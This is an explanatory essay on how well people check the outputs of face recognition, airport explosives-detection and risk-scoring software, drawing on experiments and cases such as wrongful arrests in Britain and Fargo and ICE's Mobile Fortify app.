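An officer who checks a face recognition match can see the evidence behind it, unlike a caseworker who receives a harm score. The software presents two photographs, and the officer has to judge whether they show the same person. People recognise their friends without effort, but strangers' faces are much harder to match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) puts the usual error rate for unfamiliar faces at more than 10%.

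### How the software finds a match

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares two templates and produces a similarity score. The agency chooses a threshold, often on the supplier's advice, and the software reports a match when a score exceeds it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but the software also misses more people it should recognise.

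Engineers describe a threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. A rate of one in a million is negligible when a border gate compares a traveller's face with one passport photo, but a police search compares one face with a whole database. The UK's police national database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). At one in a million, a search for somebody who isn't in it would return about 19 wrong people. Database searches therefore need much stricter thresholds than passport gates, or an officer has to pick through a list of candidates.

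The wrong people who pass a threshold resemble the person sought. If a detective searches with a picture of a burglar, a thin-faced man of about 20 with curly hair, the software gives low scores to women, older men and men with round faces, so the detective never sees them. The wrong candidates who remain are other thin-faced young men, and the stricter the threshold, the more they look like the burglar. An officer may still be able to tell them apart by a scar or a mole, which the software may ignore. But if people and software rely on the same features, the software's mistakes will also fool the officer.

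### An experiment with 801 reviewers

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (October 2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues measured how well untrained people catch the mistakes of four commercial algorithms. DHS, ICE's parent department, sponsored the study.

The researchers started with high-quality, passport-style photographs of 2,091 people. They set each algorithm to false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, and sorted its false matches into the three bands between those settings. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band to get the hardest cases. Each of the 801 volunteers saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, of which nine were false matches and three showed the same person. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain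 that they showed the same person. They had no time limit, and they didn't know what the algorithm had decided.

| Algorithm's false match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

Sensitivity measures how well reviewers tell genuine pairs from false ones, whatever their general leaning towards "same" or "different". Somebody who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. The formula is

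d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where *H* is the share of genuine pairs that reviewers accept, *F* is the share of false matches that they accept, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Reviewers accepted 67% of the genuine pairs and 21% of the false matches in the strictest band, so their sensitivity there was 0.44 − (−0.80) = 1.24. The small difference in sensitivity between the first two bands could be chance, but the drop in the strictest band is too large for that.

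Even in the strictest band, untrained people caught about 79% of the false matches, which is useful protection. But they missed more than twice as many as in the loosest band.

A strict threshold is still better than a loose one, because it protects far more people than the reviewers do. In a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept nearly 90 of them. An algorithm set to one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two. But the few people wrongly matched at the strict setting look more like the person the police want, so an officer is more likely to confirm the mistake.

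The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, although the algorithms had scored them all higher than any false match. Three quarters of the pairs in the experiment were false, so the volunteers may have come to expect two different people. Officers who see mostly correct matches may instead accept more of the false ones.

Reviewers' performance also varied by algorithm. All four algorithms were about equally accurate, but in the strictest band, reviewers' sensitivity ranged from 1.06 to 1.44. The published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst. An agency that compares products only on accuracy would miss this difference. With just three pairs per algorithm in each band, a few unusually similar faces could account for some of the gap, so a buyer should run a larger test before relying on the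 difference.

Police working from a blurred security camera image would probably do worse than the volunteers, and trained examiners would probably do better. Unlike the volunteers, most officers also know that the software has already reported a match.

### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

Howard and two colleagues had examined this effect six years earlier. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces to judge, and discarded the answers of 33 who got an easy pair of celebrities wrong. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from either a computer or a human. For each pair, half of this group saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels carried no information about the right answer.

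| What the volunteers saw | False pairs accepted | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed the answers without making the volunteers measurably worse at telling faces apart. Howard and colleagues concluded that the volunteers were still looking at the faces but had changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. If that is right, telling officers to look more carefully will not remove the effect, which is a form of automation bias.

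Volunteers followed labels from a human as much as labels from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted people than computers to identify a face. A second officer who hears the first one's opinion is therefore not a fully independent check, which is a problem for rules such as the EU AI Act's requirement that two people verify certain matches.

Other researchers found similar results. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Barragan and colleagues later replicated Howard's result and found a stronger bias when the nose and mouth were covered.

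If officers receive only the pairs that the software has matched, they know its result as soon as a pair appears. The agency could hide the result by mixing in pairs that the software had rejected, including planted test cases with known answers. Officers would then have a reason to treat "different people" as a normal answer, and the agency would learn how often they mistake a lookalike for the same person.

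### What observers saw in London's police vans

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras on a van filmed passers-by, and the software compared their faces with a watchlist of up to 2,401 people. When it reported a possible match, operators in the van, usually two, judged whether the alert was credible. If they thought it was, colleagues in the street tried to stop the person and check their identity.

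Researchers spent more than 50 hours observing six of these operations. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2020) reports the results alongside those of a separate study in South Wales.

| London operation | Alerts | Judged credible | Proved correct by an identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
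| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

The operators rejected 16 of the 43 alerts, so they were not approving everything. But identity checks confirmed only nine of the 27 they accepted. The other 18 were not all mistaken stops, because officers could lose a person in the crowd before checking their identity, and the article doesn't give the number of stops. Some of the 16 rejected alerts may also have been right, since nobody checked those people's identities.

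In London, but not in South Wales, operators who disagreed about whether to intervene always ended up intervening. One likely reason is that stopping the person is the easiest way for an officer to settle a doubt. A stop takes the officer a few minutes and may catch someone wanted for a violent offence. If the match is wrong, the person stopped bears the inconvenience and embarrassment.

Fussey and colleagues observed other pressures in the same direction. At a briefing before one of the Stratford operations, an officer called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Operators spent long, dull days watching a screen, and the rare alerts came as a relief. South Wales Police trained its operators to ignore similarity scores and look at the faces, but operators commonly read high scores aloud. In London, high scores swayed several decisions towards a stop.

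Sometimes operators hardly had time to check a match. In Soho an operator tried to alert colleagues to one, but the radio and the tablet computers failed. By then the man had walked almost the length of Leicester Square, so the operator left the van and ran after him. A closer look showed that he didn't have the moles of the man on the watchlist, and that his eyes were a different colour. An operator with a minute to spare could have seen both differences on the screen.

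Operators in South Wales rejected far more alerts. At the system's first deployment, around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, they judged 78 of 2,632 alerts (3%) credible. Many watchlist photographs were poor, and some, taken during surveillance operations, showed people squinting or tilting their heads. South Wales Police later obtained better photographs, raised the threshold and upgraded the algorithm. In the remaining deployments up to March 2018, operators accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30%). Better alerts probably explain much more of the tenfold rise in the acceptance rate than greater trust among operators does. One operator became less willing to believe the system after a run of bad alerts.

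### Live face recognition since the trials

The London figures are now old. Wilding reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system in 2023 and found "a substantial improvement" in accuracy. The force cited this as evidence that the system was free of bias, but Fussey objected that there was too little data to support that conclusion.

In the main British ruling, in August 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws. The case was brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The judges thought that officers had too much freedom to choose who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. Fussey and colleagues point out that operators also use discretion when they confirm or reject a match, which the judges did not address. A force could therefore respond to the ruling by tightening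 its rules on watchlists and camera locations without changing how operators in the van review matches.

Forces paused live deployments for nearly two years after the ruling and then expanded them. They scanned 8.6 million faces across the UK in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology from Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Officers had stopped Thompson after a mistaken match, questioned him for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. The judges had not ruled when Wilding wrote about the case in April.

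The force's lawyer told the court that misidentification was "a vanishingly small problem". That may well be true as a share of all faces scanned, but operators see only the alerts, so their work depends on how many of those are wrong. Thompson's experience shows that the street check, which is supposed to correct operators' mistakes, can amount to an interrogation in which an innocent person has to prove who he is.

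### A second look that confirmed the mistake

British police also use face recognition after a crime, to search custody photographs for a suspect caught on camera. They run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the police national database. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, says police should treat a match as intelligence, not fact, so an officer has to assess it before anyone makes an arrest.

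Police forces have also used human review to argue for looser software settings. Tests for the Home Office found that at certain settings, false positive rates were 5.5% for black faces and 4.0% for Asian faces, but 0.04% for white faces. Wilding found that police forces knew about the bias and lobbied to keep using such settings because they produced more leads. The forces argued that the risk was low because human operators would decide whether to arrest anyone. Black and Asian suspects therefore depended most on those operators to catch errors, since their false positive rates were at least 100 times the rate for white faces.

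In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town 100 miles away that he had never visited. Face recognition software had matched his custody photograph with security footage of the burglar. Police had the photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours.

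Thames Valley Police defended the arrest, telling Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the investigating officers had made "their own visual assessment" that Choudhury was the man in the footage. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had a bigger nose, lighter skin and no beard. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they could see from the pictures that he was the wrong man. If so, comparing the two faces could have prevented the arrest, but the officers who compared them beforehand got it wrong.

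Even a careful comparison would have been a weak safeguard on its own, because the software had selected Choudhury for his resemblance to the burglar. Evidence of where he was that day would have provided a separate check. The force apologised for his distress, denied that the arrest was unlawful, and told him that bias in the technology may have caused the match. But an officer told him there was no need to raise the case as part of "wider organisational learning", because a strategic review was already under way.

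Officers can make a wrongful arrest even when the software's results give them good reason to doubt the match. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a black man it had wrongly arrested as a stalking suspect, who was 32nd on the list of suggested matches. If the list named 32 different people for one suspect, at least 31 of those matches were wrong.

### The photograph that nobody asked about

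Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was arrested after police ran a face recognition search on the wrong picture. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake ID through their own face recognition software. The software matched it to Lipps, and they passed her name to Fargo.

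A Fargo detective then made the expected human check by comparing the bank's surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. Lipps became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). But Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with images from the surveillance video. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained that someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person in its photograph. Even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card.

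The detectives could have discovered this by asking West Fargo which picture it had searched. They could also have sent the surveillance images to the state's face recognition service, as Zibolski did once he learned of the mistake in March 2026. Most usefully, they could have checked where Lipps had been. Her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced them. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but charged nobody in their own case because they did not think they had enough evidence.

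Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she remained in custody until Christmas Eve. Part of that time related to alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee case, so the match may not account for all of it. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint alleges that the detective sought the arrest warrant without a thorough investigation, and that the woman in the video differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

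Zibolski acknowledged errors and barred his detectives from relying on other police departments' software. Under the new rules, described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), only state or federal agencies may run searches for them, and unit commanders must track every submission. Those records should make it easier to establish which picture somebody searched. The rules would protect suspects better if they also required evidence beyond the photographs, such as proof that the person was in the state.

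### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers now make similar checks in the street, with much less time. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at somebody's face, and the app searches a bank of 200 million images. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the result can include the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. In an email quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, ICE told officers to use the app on people whose identity they do not know. In those cases the officer has no other name to compare with the one the app returns.

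Officials have described the meaning of a match in different ways. DHS says the app can "determine or verify" identity (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials went further and told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. In his account, reported by Common Dreams, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

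An officer has some reason to be cautious about a birth certificate, because it has no photograph and the person carrying it may not be the person it names. But it is evidence independent of the face comparison, which the Fargo detectives lacked. A face match also can't establish immigration status by itself. It links a face to a record, and the record may be out of date, for example if the person has since become a citizen. An officer who treats the match as definitive won't catch a mistaken match or an error in the record.

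An officer given the permission Thompson describes can still believe the birth certificate but, as with ICE's risk score, following the software is easier to defend than overruling it. Even so, DHS relies on human review when it argues that its immigration tools are not high-impact.

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officers scanned a detained woman twice with ICE's facial recognition app and got two different names, both wrong. A Customs and Border Protection official described this in testimony that 404 Media obtained and published in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The conflicting names showed that something was wrong, but if the officers had scanned her only once, they would have seen one name and no sign of the error.

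Officers could ask for a person's name and date of birth before they look at the app's result. If the answers agree with the app, the match is very probably right, since a lookalike is unlikely to share both. If they disagree, the match may still be right, because some people will lie, but officers would have good reason to take fingerprints, which the app can also read, before detaining anyone. Scanning everyone twice would not solve the problem of false matches, because a close lookalike may come up both times.

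People cannot decline a scan, and the government will keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years, according to a DHS document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

Many more officers may soon have to judge such matches. According to Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, ICE plans to give local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, an app that scans faces to check immigration status. Local officers generally know less about immigration records than ICE officers do, so they will find it harder to notice when the app has identified someone correctly but shown an outdated record.

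## Airport baggage screeners, and experiments with officials who are shown a score

Airport baggage screeners, like officers who check face matches, judge images that software has already marked. Researchers know much more about how well the screeners perform, because they can add a fake bomb to an X-ray image and see whether the screener finds it. Most of this research comes from Adrian Schwaninger's group of psychologists at a Swiss university, who test working screeners on realistic simulators.

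### A red frame on an X-ray image

Explosives detection software uses properties such as density to find material in a bag that could be explosive, and draws a red frame around it on the screener's image. In most countries a marked bag goes straight to a secondary search, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the research centre that Schwaninger chairs. In that search, a second screener tests the bag for traces of explosive or opens it. In other countries, the first screener examines the framed area and either clears the bag or sends it to be searched. That screener reviews a flag in the same sense that a police officer reviews a passenger match.

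Airports let screeners clear alarms because so many are false. Machines that meet the current European standard catch 75% to 90% of explosives but also flag 6% to 20% of harmless bags. At the 20% rate, searching every flagged bag would hold up the queue.

Some alarms are much easier to judge than others. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires, and trained screeners learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive, which somebody could combine with the other parts after the checkpoint, often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, so the screener has little to go on except the red frame.

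### Correct alarms that screeners dismissed

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners with three versions of the software (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, 2020). The first resembled the machines then in use. The second produced fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third simulated an airport that used the software on only a quarter of bags. CASRA's newsletter gives the results.

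| Version | Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the first version, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so they and the machine together found fewer of these explosives than the machine would have found alone. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. Ignoring true alarms is the opposite of rubber-stamping and is more dangerous at an airport.

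In the last two columns, the share of alarms that screeners escalated almost exactly matches the share that were correct. But screeners dismissed many of the correct alarms and escalated some false ones, so the match is not evidence of excellent judgement.

The screeners escalated correct alarms more often than false ones. They cleared most of the false alarms, so the version that marked 20% of harmless bags led to hardly more unnecessary searches than the other two. With all three versions, they found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs.

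The cry-wolf effect may be stronger at real checkpoints. Explosives appear in 1% to 2% of the images screeners see at work, and nearly all of those explosives are tests. At the first version's error rates, only about 4% to 8% of alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment.

### Missing what the machine missed

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, studied a harder task. They hid bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical items, and gave 100 screeners up to 15 seconds for each image. One group saw the devices in separate trays without help from the software. A second group saw the same trays with red frames added by the software, and a third saw the devices packed in bags, also with frames. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs.

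| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms that screeners escalated | 13% | 8% |

Screeners and software together found roughly half of the bombs in trays and 40% of those in bags. Searching every item the software marked would have found 75% without anybody looking at the images. The software helped screeners find more bombs in trays than they found unaided, but they lost part of the benefit by overruling correct alarms.

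Huegli and colleagues say that screeners missed unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the software, a form of automation bias. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it for bombs inside bags, because no group screened packed bags without the software. The screeners might have missed most of those bombs anyway. How much screeners said they trusted the software in a questionnaire also wasn't significantly related to how often they followed it, so an agency can't measure over-reliance by asking staff how much they trust the system.

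A third experiment had more encouraging results. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners on bags containing bombs, guns or knives that were not hidden in electronics. The software again marked three quarters of the bombs, but screeners found between 90% and 93% of them. Even if they escalated every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones.

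For some screeners in this experiment, the software sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that also contained a gun or knife. These screeners found about 8% fewer knives than those whose false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. This may be because people stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. A reviewer can therefore correctly dismiss a flag and still miss a threat because of it.

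### Sending every alarm to a search

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) concluded that screeners should not decide on explosives alarms. In their two experiments at two international airports, reported in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, searching every marked bag detected more explosives than letting screeners clear alarms. It also produced slightly more false alarms, which they thought an airport could manage. Huegli and colleagues made the same recommendation in 2022 and 2025.

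The proposal works because a search supplies new evidence and delays an innocent passenger by only a few minutes. A chemical test can tell an explosive from a harmless lump that looks identical on the screen. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of all bags without extra staff, and expects newer scanners to reduce false alarms to about that level. The same rule would be a bad one for immigration detention, where it would mean locking up everyone with a high score. But a border agency could adopt part of the proposal by requiring an officer to obtain new evidence about a flagged person instead of rereading the data behind the flag.

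Manufacturers now want screeners to stop viewing bags that the software hasn't flagged. Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that its software for detecting prohibited items had received European certification, which it said would clear the way for "alarm-only screening". In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a company representative explains that operators would see only the bags the software flags.

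Showing screeners only the images that set off an alarm would remove more protection against some threats than others. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found only 18% of the unmarked bombs in packed electronics, so little protection would be lost there. In the 2025 experiment they found most of the unmarked bombs, and Huegli and colleagues advise airports to keep people looking at every image. Neither experiment used the new software, which may miss less. But screeners who see only alarms, like most reviewers of risk flags, could not correct anything that the system let through.

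### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports also test screeners while they work. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether TIP inserted it. If so, the screener checks the image again without the item; otherwise, somebody searches the bag.

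TIP lets an airport calculate the share of planted knives that each screener catches, because the airport knows about every one. If a screener misses a real knife, the passenger takes it on board and the airport probably never finds out. TIP also makes threats more common, which matters because people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

The best evidence that TIP measures a useful skill comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The paper analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average pass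 rate of 79%, that would mean an increase to about 85%.

A fair score needs many tests, however, because some planted items are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how this changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

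new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the old reliability. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Taking *k* as 1.71, or 159 images, raises it to 0.8, the recommended minimum when a poor score has consequences for an employee. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images because most screeners were scoring over 90% and there was less difference between them. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures.

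TIP scores also overstate how many real threats a screener would find. Covert tests produced lower detection rates, and screeners in earlier research considered about a third of planted images unrealistic.

This form of TIP records hits and misses but not false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score. Some systems insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so that the airport can count false alarms too. To protect travellers from wrongful suspicion, an agency would need this second kind of test, with planted cases in which the right answer is to reject the flag.

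### Lay people with a defendant's risk score

A screener can check a suspicious bag by opening it, but nobody can check a person's risk score by inspecting the person. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, addressed this problem by using old cases. They built a score like those that US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Because they tested it on people whom courts had released, they knew who had later missed court or been arrested again.

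Green and Chen recruited 554 people online. Each estimated the risk for 25 defendants from short profiles, with extra pay for accuracy. About half also saw the score, which used the defendant's age, type of offence, and number of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The profiles contained these facts plus race and gender. The table gives the share of defendants who kept to the rules but received a high risk estimate, with 50% as the cut-off.

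| Who made the estimate | Harmless defendants rated high-risk |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 10.1% |

Participants did better when they saw the score, but they would have done better still by copying it. For every 1,000 harmless defendants, the score alone produced 101 false positives, and a person's involvement added 47. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases. This comparison puts human review at a disadvantage because participants could raise a low score as well as lower a high one, whereas an officer who is allowed only to clear flags can't create new false positives.

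Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *r* is the score, *c* is the average estimate from people who didn't see it, and *t* is the average from people who did. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 60%, and people with the score say 52%, its influence is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

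That average combines different results for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also gave estimates below the score for 37% of white defendants but only 29% of black defendants. If officers who review flags behave the same way, even a rule that lets them only reduce suspicion would help white people more than black people.

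Race had no significant effect of its own on whether participants departed from the score. They tended to go above it for defendants with many arrests and convictions, who were more often black. The score had already counted those arrests, so participants were counting them twice. An ETIAS officer who refuses the kitchen worker because she is young and has a low-paid job would be making the same mistake.

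The more confident participants were, the less accurate their estimates were, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their cases. Few people could have noticed differences in accuracy from 25 cases, but officers usually have even less evidence because they rarely learn how their cases turned out.

Seeing a score can also change how people act on a correct estimate of risk. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that public decisions usually balance risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on their experiments, reports that people who saw scores became more averse to risk. Two officers could therefore agree that a traveller poses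 a 10% risk, but the one who saw that figure on a screen might be more likely to refuse entry.

### Officials who did not simply follow the score

People recruited online have no training and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants decided on teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's.

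In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The effect was the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so removing the software would not have solved the problem.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm to select families for checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade, and officials elsewhere may not share it.

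The most favourable evidence comes from real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score calculated from county records and decide whether to investigate a family. A software fault produced some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what those scores should have been, and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

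The hotline staff also narrowed a racial gap. The difference between black and white children in the share of cases investigated was 9%, and it would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm every time. This is the reverse of what Green and Chen found among lay people. It doesn't establish that each decision was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a child if the county had done the opposite.

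Experienced officials don't always use their discretion to be more lenient than a tool recommends, however. Green and Chen describe earlier research on Kentucky, where a risk tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share that judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, then fell back towards its old level. Like ICE officers before 2017, the judges overrode many recommendations to release.

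### Why some reviewers catch errors and others add them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse: error detection, in which a person finds and corrects the system's mistakes, and synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either could alone. Synergy is harder because the reviewer must also leave correct outputs alone. The baggage screeners detected many errors when they cleared false alarms, but they also cleared true alarms and so lost the benefit for bare explosives.

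Access to independent information explains much of the difference between the studies. The hotline staff knew what the caller had said and could check the family's records, so a badly wrong score would conflict with something else they knew. Green and Chen's participants had almost no information that the score hadn't already used. Airport screeners can be in either position, depending on what is in the bag. They can find wires and a detonator in an X-ray image without help, but they have no independent way to identify a bare explosive.

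Experience helps when it gives people a skill that doesn't depend on the software. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that experienced screeners were good at detecting complete bombs without alarms, and that alarms helped them only with bare explosives. Alarms substantially helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both. If an agency hires inexperienced reviewers because it expects the software to handle the difficult detection, those reviewers will therefore need the software more than experienced ones would and be less able to correct its errors.

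Feedback works better in some tasks than in others. Screeners learn immediately and with certainty whether they have found a planted knife. Green and Chen tried immediate feedback in a second set of experiments, where participants learned after each estimate what the defendant or borrower had done. It was the only arrangement that didn't reliably make people more accurate than those who worked without a score. One likely reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a defendant with a 20% risk misses court, the estimate may still have been right, but a participant might react by rating the next person too high.

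Workload makes both kinds of mistake more common. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people under heavy workloads ignored more alarms, and others in which people with complex or multiple tasks overlooked more of what the system had failed to flag. Someone without time to examine a case can only follow the system or ignore it, and will usually do whichever has caused less trouble in the past.

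### Judging before the score appears

The second set of experiments, reported in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also tested having people record their own estimate before they see the score, a precaution that many experts recommend. In these experiments, 1,156 people assessed defendants and 732 assessed loan applicants, with 40 cases each. Some saw the score from the start. Others saw it only after recording an estimate, which they could then change. The people who made their own estimate first were the most accurate in both tasks.

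The improvement may come partly from thinking about each case twice, not just from the order. Either way, it is good evidence that the precaution works, but only for lay people. An agency could test whether it works for officers by introducing it in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind in a court, where researchers gave a judge risk scores in only some cases, selected at random.

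Recording the first estimate also lets managers see how much each officer defers to the score. If an officer first puts the risk at 30%, sees a score of 70% and changes the estimate to 65%, the officer has moved 35 of the 40 points toward the score, an influence of 0.88. An officer who moves almost all the way to the score in every case adds little to it. The measure works only if the first estimate is sincere, and officers who expect to follow the score may soon learn to type in any number.

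Asking participants to judge before they saw the score did not remove bias. In every version of the experiment, they responded to the score differently for black and white defendants, and failed to rely on it more when it was more accurate. An individual officer can't easily see such a pattern, because each decision may look reasonable. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a second layer of oversight, in which somebody examines many decisions together and can change the system or how people use it.

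### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool must give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. There is little evidence that requiring a reason when they agree as well would improve decisions.

The closest test is another version of Green and Chen's second experiment, designed to resemble systems that treat the score as the default and require judges to justify any departure. The form was already filled in with the score as the participant's answer. People who used this form were more accurate than people without a score, but less accurate than people who made their own judgment before seeing the score. Green and Chen didn't ask participants for reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of a ready-made answer.

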